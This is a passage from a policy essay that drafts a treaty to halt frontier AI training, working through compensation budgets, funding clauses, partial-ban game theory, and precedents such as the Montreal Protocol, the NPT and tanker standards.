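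The Montreal Protocol's fund is a better model. The treaty phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its fund has operated since 1991. Members agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and rich countries contribute according to a fixed scale. The fund pays the extra cost of specific changes, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. It has also compensated chemical producers, notably in China and India, for profits they lost by closing plants early.

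| Promise | Sum | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yasuní | $3.6 billion requested | About $13 million received by 2013 |
| South Africa's partnership | Nearly $14 billion pledged | About $5.8 billion allocated by mid-2026 |
| Indonesia's partnership | $21.4 billion pledged | About $1.1 billion of public money paid by early 2025 |
| Climate finance goal | $100 billion a year | First met two years late; $136.7 billion in 2024 |
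| Montreal Protocol fund | $965 million for 2024 to 2026 | Has paid for factory conversions since 1991 |

Payment seems to work best when somebody owes a fixed share and the money buys a specific change whose cost both sides can check. The Montreal Protocol was also easier because the sums were small and some chemical companies could sell the replacements. Payment works badly when the total depends on private investors, or when donors can reconsider after every election. South Africa's experience also suggests that a region needs time and staff to plan what comes next. An economist told the investigative outlet Oxpeckers, whose article Currency republished, that planning for the area around the Komati power station should have started before the station closed. Loudoun County would likewise need a plan for its budget before the first chips were removed.

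### A budget for the first five years

A rough budget that covers the United States and a contribution to poorer countries shows which claims are expensive. It assumes that training of new frontier models stops immediately and that owners retire 15% of their remaining AI chips each year, as in the illustrative second pillar.

**Researchers and engineers.** The budget covers 50,000 people, which is consistent with Scher's estimate of how many people worldwide could advance the frontier. It counts them all as American, which probably overstates the number of Americans. Each person gets $90,000 a year for two years and $20,000 for retraining, for a total of $10 billion.

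**Construction, data-centre and supply workers.** Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that data centres supported 74,000 jobs in the state, mostly through construction, and that northern Virginia had about a quarter of the data-centre capacity in the Americas. Scaling up to the Americas as a whole gives roughly 300,000 jobs, and doubling that to allow for the building boom since then gives 600,000. If all 600,000 people got $30,000 a year for two years and $10,000 for training, the cost would be $42 billion. Many would keep their jobs, because existing data centres would still need staff and ordinary ones could still be built.

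If other data-centre regions earned as much tax per unit of capacity as Loudoun County, total revenue would be about $3.6 billion a year. With cuts of 15% a year, regions would lose 15% of that revenue in the first year, 28% in the second and 56% by the fifth. Over the five years, the losses would add up to 1.85 years of revenue, or $6.7 billion.

**Poorer countries.** The budget gives them Guterres's $3 billion every year instead of once, which is $15 billion.

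**Chip owners.** Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of about $500 billion that year. Suppose 60% of it, or $300 billion, goes to AI chips and the servers around them. Owners would destroy 56% of that equipment over five years. Compensation at the original price would be $167 billion. If compensation instead fell with the equipment's value, which dropped by a sixth of the original price each year, and owners destroyed each batch at the end of the year, the total would be $92 billion.

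| Who gets paid | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| Workers only | $52 billion |
| Workers and regions | $59 billion |
| Workers, regions and poorer countries | $74 billion |
| All of these, plus owners of one year's chips at their reduced value | $166 billion |

The support for people, regions and poorer countries averages about $15 billion a year, roughly 3% of what the three companies planned to spend in 2026. Compensating the owners as well more than doubles the cost, even though the budget covers only one year's purchases by three companies and leaves out the buildings. The owners' claims would be much larger if they included lost profits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was worth about $5 trillion in late October 2025, so compensating its shareholders for a 10% fall would have cost $500 billion.

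The job numbers are the weakest part of the budget. The budget also leaves out national taxes on wages and profits, which would fall by more than the local taxes. It excludes people who lose work to legal AI, too. At $70,000 each, every million of these workers would add $70 billion, so including them could easily cost more than everything else in the budget.

### Whether chip and data-centre owners should be paid

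The best argument for paying owners is that they would resist less. Germany's lignite companies gave up their right to sue in exchange for compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so American owners might also have a legal right to payment if the government took their chips. But courts have allowed exceptions when property endangers others. In 1928, the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried an apple tree disease, without paying for the cedars' value. Later decisions have favored owners more, so a court could rule either way on chips.

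A serious drawback of compensation, however, is that companies that expect to recover the price of their chips can keep building until the deadline at little risk, leaving more chips to retire under the treaty. Paying for oil reserves creates a similar problem. A freeze on new chips would also make existing chips scarcer, which would benefit their owners but not workers.

A reasonable compromise would be to compensate owners only for chips bought before formal negotiations began, at the chips' reduced value and up to a fixed total. Owners of data-centre buildings should get less or nothing, because they can often rent the space for ordinary computing. Ordinary savers would also lose some money, because pension funds hold shares in these companies. A state pension supplement would help the poorest of them far more cheaply than a payment to every shareholder.

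### Who could be charged

Developers whose models stay in service are the obvious ones to charge. A halt would deprive them of their next models, but it would also protect their current ones from stronger competitors. A tax on revenue from frontier models would recover some of what they gain from that protection. Developers would pass part of the tax on to customers, so revenue from public services in poorer countries should be exempt.

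The treaty's chip registry would also make a tax on chips easy to collect. If it listed the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the fund would have to charge about 17 cents an hour for each one to raise $15 billion in a year, or 8 to 9% of a $2 rental price. But if owners retire 15% of the remaining chips each year, only 44% would be left after five years, and the charge would have to rise to about 39 cents to raise the same amount. Most of the workers would need help in the first two years, at about $26 billion a year, so governments would have to lend the fund money at the start and recover it from later charges.

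Redirecting subsidies, which Newell and Simms suggest for fossil fuels, would raise less money than it seems to. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment cost the state more than $900 million in its 2023 financial year. But if companies stopped buying new equipment, ending the exemption would raise nothing because there would be no purchases to tax.

Governments could pay for the international part directly. On the scale used for the UN's regular budget, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%, so their shares of $3 billion a year would be about $660 million and $600 million. Both could afford that, but the United States has often paid its UN dues late, so the agreement should require the first contributions before it takes effect.

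It should also settle what happens if the money stops. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries accepted limits on the understanding that their compliance would depend on rich countries' help. Copying that in full would be dangerous, since one missed payment could become an excuse to train a frontier model. It would be safer to let unpaid countries postpone their chip retirements while the training limits stayed in force. The text might read:

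1. Each party shall support workers who lose their jobs because of this agreement for up to two years, with a fixed maximum for each person.
2. The fund shall pay grants for specific costs, including inspections, computing time and the replacement of lost local revenue. It shall not pay for models or profits that anyone has forgone.
3. Parties with frontier models in service shall offer other parties access to them at cost for health, education and public administration. They may suspend access only for safety reasons that the inspectorate has confirmed.
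4. Contributions follow the UN scale, in addition to a charge on registered chips. This agreement takes effect only after the fund has received the first two years of contributions.
5. If the fund falls more than a quarter short in any year, parties that receive grants may postpone chip retirement until it has recovered. The limits on training continue to apply.

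## Testing the whole draft: where the fossil fuel template fails

Even if the clauses drafted so far fit together well, the agreement could still fail, because the fossil fuel treaty relies on conditions that may not hold for AI. With fossil fuels, any cut in oil production does some good on its own, a few countries can start without the rest, people can switch to other energy, and negotiators can take several years without losing everything they set out to protect.

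### Whether partial cuts reduce the danger

The UN's climate science panel estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C. If a group of countries avoided 100 billion tonnes of emissions by leaving fuel in the ground, and nobody else burned more, they would prevent about 0.045°C of warming.

Loss of control over AI may not work like this, because one system could be enough to cause it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. If this is right, stopping nine out of ten developers would not prevent extinction if the tenth built it.

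The economist Scott Barrett's work on global public goods helps describe the difference. These goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped provide them, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Some goods suffer from this more than others. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) separates goods that depend on everyone's total effort from those that depend on the weakest effort or the best one. A later book, *Why Cooperate?*, adds goods that depend on mutual restraint and goods that depend on coordination. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces that longer list and applies part of it to superintelligence. The last column below extends it to an AI agreement.

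| Type of good | What it depends on | Barrett's example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Less misuse of AI |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Nuclear non-proliferation | Nobody trains a system that escapes control |
| Weakest link | The least careful country | Eradicating a disease | Protecting frontier weights from theft |
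| Single best effort | One country or group | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding out how to control advanced AI |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Technical standards | A common way of counting FLOP |

So the fossil fuel treaty takes its structure from an agreement on mutual restraint and applies it to a problem of aggregate effort. An AI agreement would mostly apply that structure to mutual restraint again. The table also gives a reason for mild optimism about a pause, since one laboratory that learned how to control superintelligence could publish the method for everyone.

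How much a partial ban helps depends on how dangerous each project is. If each of n developers has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance for each developer | Ten developers | Five developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |

If each project carries a 1% risk, halving the number of developers almost halves the total danger, so a partial ban works much like a partial cut in emissions. If each carries a 50% risk, halving the number makes hardly any difference. The people who most want a halt tend to think each project is very dangerous, so by their own estimates a partial halt would help least. Real developers also use similar methods and could make the same mistake, in which case reducing their number would help even less than the table indicates.

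The best reply is that AI has other harms, some of which accumulate as emissions do. For example, fewer frontier models would probably mean fewer cyberattacks, even if some countries kept building such models. There may also be no exact point at which AI becomes catastrophic. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, describes how the climate movement came to treat 1.5°C as the point where catastrophe begins, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. The essay suggests that people who argue about when AI turns dangerous may be making the same mistake. That is a fair warning about slogans, but a risk that rises gradually can still end in one irreversible event.

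This limits how far a drafter can apply the principle that richer countries act first. Poorer countries can start retiring chips later than the United States, but the ban on frontier training has to apply to everyone from the same day.

### What a partial club achieves

Suppose countries that produce 30% of the world's oil stop at once. If other producers don't react, world output falls by 30%. If they replace half of the missing oil, it still falls by 15%, or about 15 million barrels a day. *The case for a supply side climate treaty* adds that the shortage raises fuel prices everywhere, so even people in countries that ignore the treaty use less.

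If the United States stopped training frontier models and no other country did, Chinese developers would reach the old frontier after six or seven months and then pass it, based on estimates by Scher and colleagues and by Finke. They might take somewhat longer because they would have nobody to copy, but the halt would still only delay the risk by months rather than permanently reduce it.

How much a country can slow frontier AI by stopping depends more on how close it is to the frontier than on how much computing power it has. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15%. If every country except the United States stopped, about a quarter of that power would drop out and the frontier would move almost as fast as before. If the United States and China both stopped, the world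 would gain the time that the best remaining country needed to catch up. That delay would probably be much longer than in the first case, but nobody knows how long, because companies could move researchers and weights to a country outside the agreement.

A country can sometimes benefit from acting first, even if no other country follows. Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 if nobody acted. If the United States alone made the cuts in the Montreal Protocol, the loss would still be 49%, against 1.2% with a treaty. Yet the agency thought the benefits to Americans of acting alone would be 65 times the costs, because the damage would be delayed by decades. A country that stopped developing frontier AI on its own would get a far shorter delay and would give up its lead.

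A small club might still build a norm that influences countries outside it. AI Impacts points to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, even against opponents that had none. Landmines are a closer precedent for a club that starts without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but legal trade in them almost disappeared and the United States followed many of the rules for years. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Norms of this kind seem to spread well in peacetime and weaken when members feel threatened. A secret training run may also leave no visible evidence, unlike a mine, whose victims journalists can photograph.

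*International Agreement to Leave Fossil Fuels in the Ground* treats a club of countries that restrict supply as one way to begin. An AI club could have more leverage over non-members than an oil club, because most of them would need imported chips, while a country outside an oil treaty may have its own oil. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of the designs, factories, memory and machines behind advanced AI chips. Together, they could slow AI development in non-member countries.

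They could not do so indefinitely. Muhammad Amir writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that within a year of tighter American chip controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Making phone chips is much easier than equipping a frontier data centre, so this example is weaker evidence than Amir suggests. But a chip embargo gives China a strong reason to build its own industry, and each year of progress on that weakens the club.

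### What a country gains by staying out

act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, compares the temptations to cheat. The post ranks each country's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). With climate change in the long run, a country scores 4 if everyone cuts emissions and only 3 if it pollutes while others cut, because it has to live in the damaged climate too. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, a country scores 3 if everyone holds back and 4 if it wins alone. It also scores 2 if everyone races and 1 if it holds back while a rival wins. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does.

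This ranking assumes that the winner can control what it builds, as act65 recognises. If racing probably ends in loss of control, then winning alone may be worth only 1, and holding back together becomes the best outcome for both. For the ranking to change, political leaders need to believe this and know that their rivals do too, but they don't need to be certain. Shared evidence about failures of control could therefore help an AI agreement as much as money could.

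The post treats the race as a single round, which is too pessimistic. Developers release stronger models every few months, so governments get repeated chances to observe each other and respond. The post may also be too optimistic about climate change. The damage has been visible for decades, and large producers still haven't joined a treaty to stop extraction.

### Whether anything can replace frontier AI

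A ban is easier to accept if people can get what they want another way. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) argues that this partly explains why governments protected the ozone layer but did so little about the climate. Companies had fairly cheap replacements for CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that did most of the damage, while clean energy was expensive. Solar and wind power have since become much cheaper, and the fossil fuel treaty's third pillar depends on them.

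Under the draft, people such as programmers and translators would keep using today's AI models for most of what they already use them for, whereas a town that closes its coal plant needs another source of electricity at once. For some scientific work, specialised systems could do more than these general models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has saved biologists years of laboratory work, and it could not plan a cyberattack.

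Specialised systems are less useful where nobody has defined the problem or collected the data. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, and most questions in medicine have no comparable dataset. People also expect frontier AI to make discoveries that no existing tool can make. As *Notes from the other existential risk* puts it, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. The replacement for coal provides the same electricity, but under a halt on frontier AI, people would have to give up benefits they haven't had yet and may greatly overestimate.

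Military value makes substitution even harder. In a speech to the Security Council reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), António Guterres described today's wars as proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. A solar panel works just as well if the neighbour burns coal, but a model that defends a network in 2026 may be of little use against an attacker with a model from 2028. No existing model can therefore replace a frontier one while a rival is free to build something better.

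Armies might accept older models if they had proof that their rivals had stopped building better ones. Navies accepted old battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty because nobody else was building new ones. Inspection therefore has to make it easier for armies to give up better models, as solar power makes it easier for countries to give up coal. It would not end the competition, however. The naval powers soon began competing in cruisers, which the treaty limited much less strictly, and armies denied better models would probably put more money into drones and into running existing models faster.

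Armed forces also need oil, but a fossil fuel treaty could let them be among the last to give it up. They cause around 5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so cuts by everyone else would still be worth making. An AI agreement can't include the same concession, because one exempt military laboratory could train the system everyone else had agreed not to build.

### Whether negotiators have time

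More than seven years after Newell and Simms proposed a fossil fuel treaty, governments have not begun negotiating one. The delay seriously harms the climate, but a treaty that begins in 2030 could still close mines that would otherwise operate until 2060.

Negotiators would have much less time with AI than with fossil fuels. If the compute behind the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 125-fold during a three-year negotiation like the one for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and about 78,000-fold over seven years. That rate may well be impossible to sustain for seven years, but even a small part of that growth would make most of the numbers in a draft obsolete before anyone signed.

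On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres would start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

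Even if governments meet that deadline, they will not have agreed to halt anything. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so somebody else will have to keep up the pressure. The framework could still save time later, because a halt requires agreed methods for testing models and checking what data centres do, and officials could develop both before they agree on a training limit.

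Governments can move quickly when few of them have to agree. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty that banned most nuclear tests in less than two weeks in July 1963, although earlier talks had gone on for years. The Montreal Protocol took about nine months of formal negotiations. Two governments could therefore write a short ban on frontier training first and leave the fund and the chip retirements for a later protocol.

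The three nuclear powers could also stop testing before they had a treaty. They suspended their tests in November 1958 while they negotiated, with no inspectors to check. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb ever made within two months. An AI standstill would face the same danger, so even a temporary one should begin with inspectors in the largest data centres.

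### The case against any halt

Opponents' strongest argument is that a halt would deprive people of frontier AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose frontier AI would soon prevent 1% of those deaths, perhaps through better drugs. Each year of a halt would then result in 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, a halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 13,000 for each year it lasted to save as many lives as were lost.

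A one-year halt is easy to justify if the total risk is 10%, as Scher and colleagues assume, but if the total risk is one in 10,000, the halt would have to remove three-quarters of it. The 1% figure is invented, and existing models would provide some of the same benefits during a halt. Still, the calculation shows why reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions without being indifferent to human life.

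Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think people and organisations will adopt it too slowly for capability alone to determine its effects. For instance, a model might design a drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so there would be little scarcity for a policy to protect. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

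Resilience can include making sure hospitals can work without their computers, as well as the software repairs and DNA screening that open-weight models already make necessary. None of this requires China's consent or a definition of frontier AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to defending the status quo for its own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

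Their approach seems right for most misuse of AI, because a society can learn from one attack and prepare for the next. It is much weaker against a system that could defeat every defence at the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but report that in their own tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. That is some evidence against a sudden jump, but the result may not hold for long, given METR's findings about automated research at Anthropic.

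Climate campaigners had a similar dispute, in which many of them treated adaptation as surrender for years. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that Al Gore called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness in 1992 and had changed his mind by 2008, when flood defences and similar work had already fallen behind. An AI agreement could avoid the same mistake by paying for resilience from its fund. Resilience would also reduce the damage if the halt failed.

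Amir objects that each government would have to slow down today without knowing whether its rival was doing the same, and that a secret project might give that rival a military advantage. Amir prefers rules that help a country even if nobody else obeys them, such as keeping a person in charge of every decision to kill, or setting up crisis hotlines between governments. Both measures are worth having, but they wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

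The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while under constant attack. It says Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight system against Taiwanese government websites. This is a good argument against retiring every existing model, but a weaker one against the draft's first pillar, because defenders would keep the tools they have, and neither they nor attackers could lawfully train stronger ones.

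Poorer countries may resist the draft because they want more AI. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Tackle Climate Change, Keep Fossil Fuels in the Ground* (2021) similarly calls developing countries the biggest sticking point for a fossil fuel treaty, because many of them still need energy and income that richer countries already have. The draft's second pillar would end chip production, which would make the regional pools almost impossible to build. A better version would let pools in monitored sites take over some of the chips that rich countries are due to destroy.

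The AI industry is divided over whether to slow down. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

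### What a drafter could borrow instead

Other treaties and policies solve some of these problems better than the fossil fuel template. The table includes the rules on oil tankers, which Barrett uses as an example of good design.

| Template | Failure it helps to repair | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear NPT | A single project could cause the whole harm | Countries that refuse to join, and resentment of those with a lead |
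| Montreal Protocol | Countries gain by staying out, and rules change too slowly | The lack of a full substitute |
| Tanker standards | Inspectors can't easily see a violation | Equipment that companies have already sold |
| Tradable permits | Limits waste scarce compute on less valuable work | One buyer could collect enough compute for a dangerous run |

The **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)**, the original model for the fossil fuel treaty, would suit the first pillar because it also depends on restraint and gives inspectors a continuing role. People disagree about how well it has worked. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it one of history's most successful agreements, while the Washington Free Beacon counts four more nuclear-armed countries since it took effect. That count is harsh, because Finke notes that Israel probably had weapons before the treaty and that Israel, India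 and Pakistan never signed it. Of the four, only North Korea joined, left and built a bomb. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

The Free Beacon better explains why many countries did not build nuclear weapons. They believed the United States would defend them, so they had less need for their own. A promise of cheap AI for clinics would not meet that need for security. The closest equivalent might be a clause requiring the United States and China to provide experts and defensive tools to any member that suffers a serious AI-enabled attack. Without some such guarantee, a government that fears its neighbour has good reason to keep a secret AI project.

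It would be a mistake for an AI agreement to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of members into nuclear and non-nuclear states. India has refused to join that treaty for more than half a century, and it would probably react the same way to a list of recognised AI powers.

**The Montreal Protocol** is the best model for dealing with countries that do not join a treaty. Members could not trade CFCs, or products that contained them, with non-members. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Barrett explains that under these rules a country that stayed out would lose most of its market, so each country did better by joining once enough others had. The treaty's fund for poorer members had raised $1.6 billion by 2006, and non-payment was not a serious problem.

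Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing to non-members, and refuse to buy AI services from them. Members should not copy the two-thirds rule, because on Epoch AI's figures the United States could satisfy it alone. It would be better to name the United States and China as required members, as the draft first pillar does.

Trade limits also need many countries to take part. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna has punished countries for overfishing, but Barrett reports that the punishments have had little effect because the commission has only about 35 members and the fish can be sold elsewhere. An AI agreement without China would have the same weakness. Another clause of the Montreal Protocol allowed for a ban on products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The parties later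 decided that they could not enforce such a ban. Customs officers would find it just as hard to recognise software that a forbidden model had written.

The protocol's rules on exemptions are stricter than MIRI's. A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and has no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers qualified for years, but members had to approve the amounts and manufacturers had to look for replacements. Exemptions can still grow. In 2005, when rich countries were supposed to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide, the United States got permission to use more than a third of its 1991 amount, partly for strawberries and tomatoes.

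The Montreal Protocol's most useful feature for AI may be its procedure for adjusting limits. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without another round of ratification. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to lower a training cap as training methods improve. Neither the United States nor China would like being outvoted, but a drafter could offer each a veto over raising the cap but not over lowering it.

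**Tanker standards.** From the 1920s, governments tried to limit how much oily water tankers could release near the coast. Nobody could watch every ship, so the limits did little. In the 1970s, governments required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. An inspector in port could see whether a ship had them, and Barrett describes compliance as perfect. By late 2003, countries in the agreement registered almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage. Ports could turn away ships that didn't comply, so shipowners had a reason to follow the rule even if their own government didn't care.

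The AI equivalent would be a chip that can run models but cannot join a large training cluster. If the biggest markets refused all other chips, manufacturers would probably build the limit into everything they sold. Inspectors could then check equipment instead of trying to work out what a data centre was computing. But the technology isn't ready, and it wouldn't affect the millions of chips that companies already own.

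**Tradable permits.** In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on the total compute used for high-stakes training, with permits that developers can buy and sell. Permits would direct scarce compute to whoever valued it most, and their sale could help pay for the third pillar. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Christoph cites the European Union's carbon market, where regulators gave out too many permits at first but covered emissions have since fallen by roughly 47%. He also acknowledges that developers might split runs into smaller ones to avoid the rules.

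The larger problem is that trading concentrates compute. Suppose an inspectorate sells permits for 10^26 FLOP a year. That would cover a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP, or a single run a hundred times as large. This difference doesn't matter in a carbon market because the effect on the climate depends only on total emissions. The discount for safeguards could make the problem worse. A developer that needed half as many permits could use the same number to train a model with twice the compute, and the tests that earned the discount might not apply to the larger model. A permit market would therefore be safe only with a fixed compute limit on each model that nobody could buy the right to exceed.
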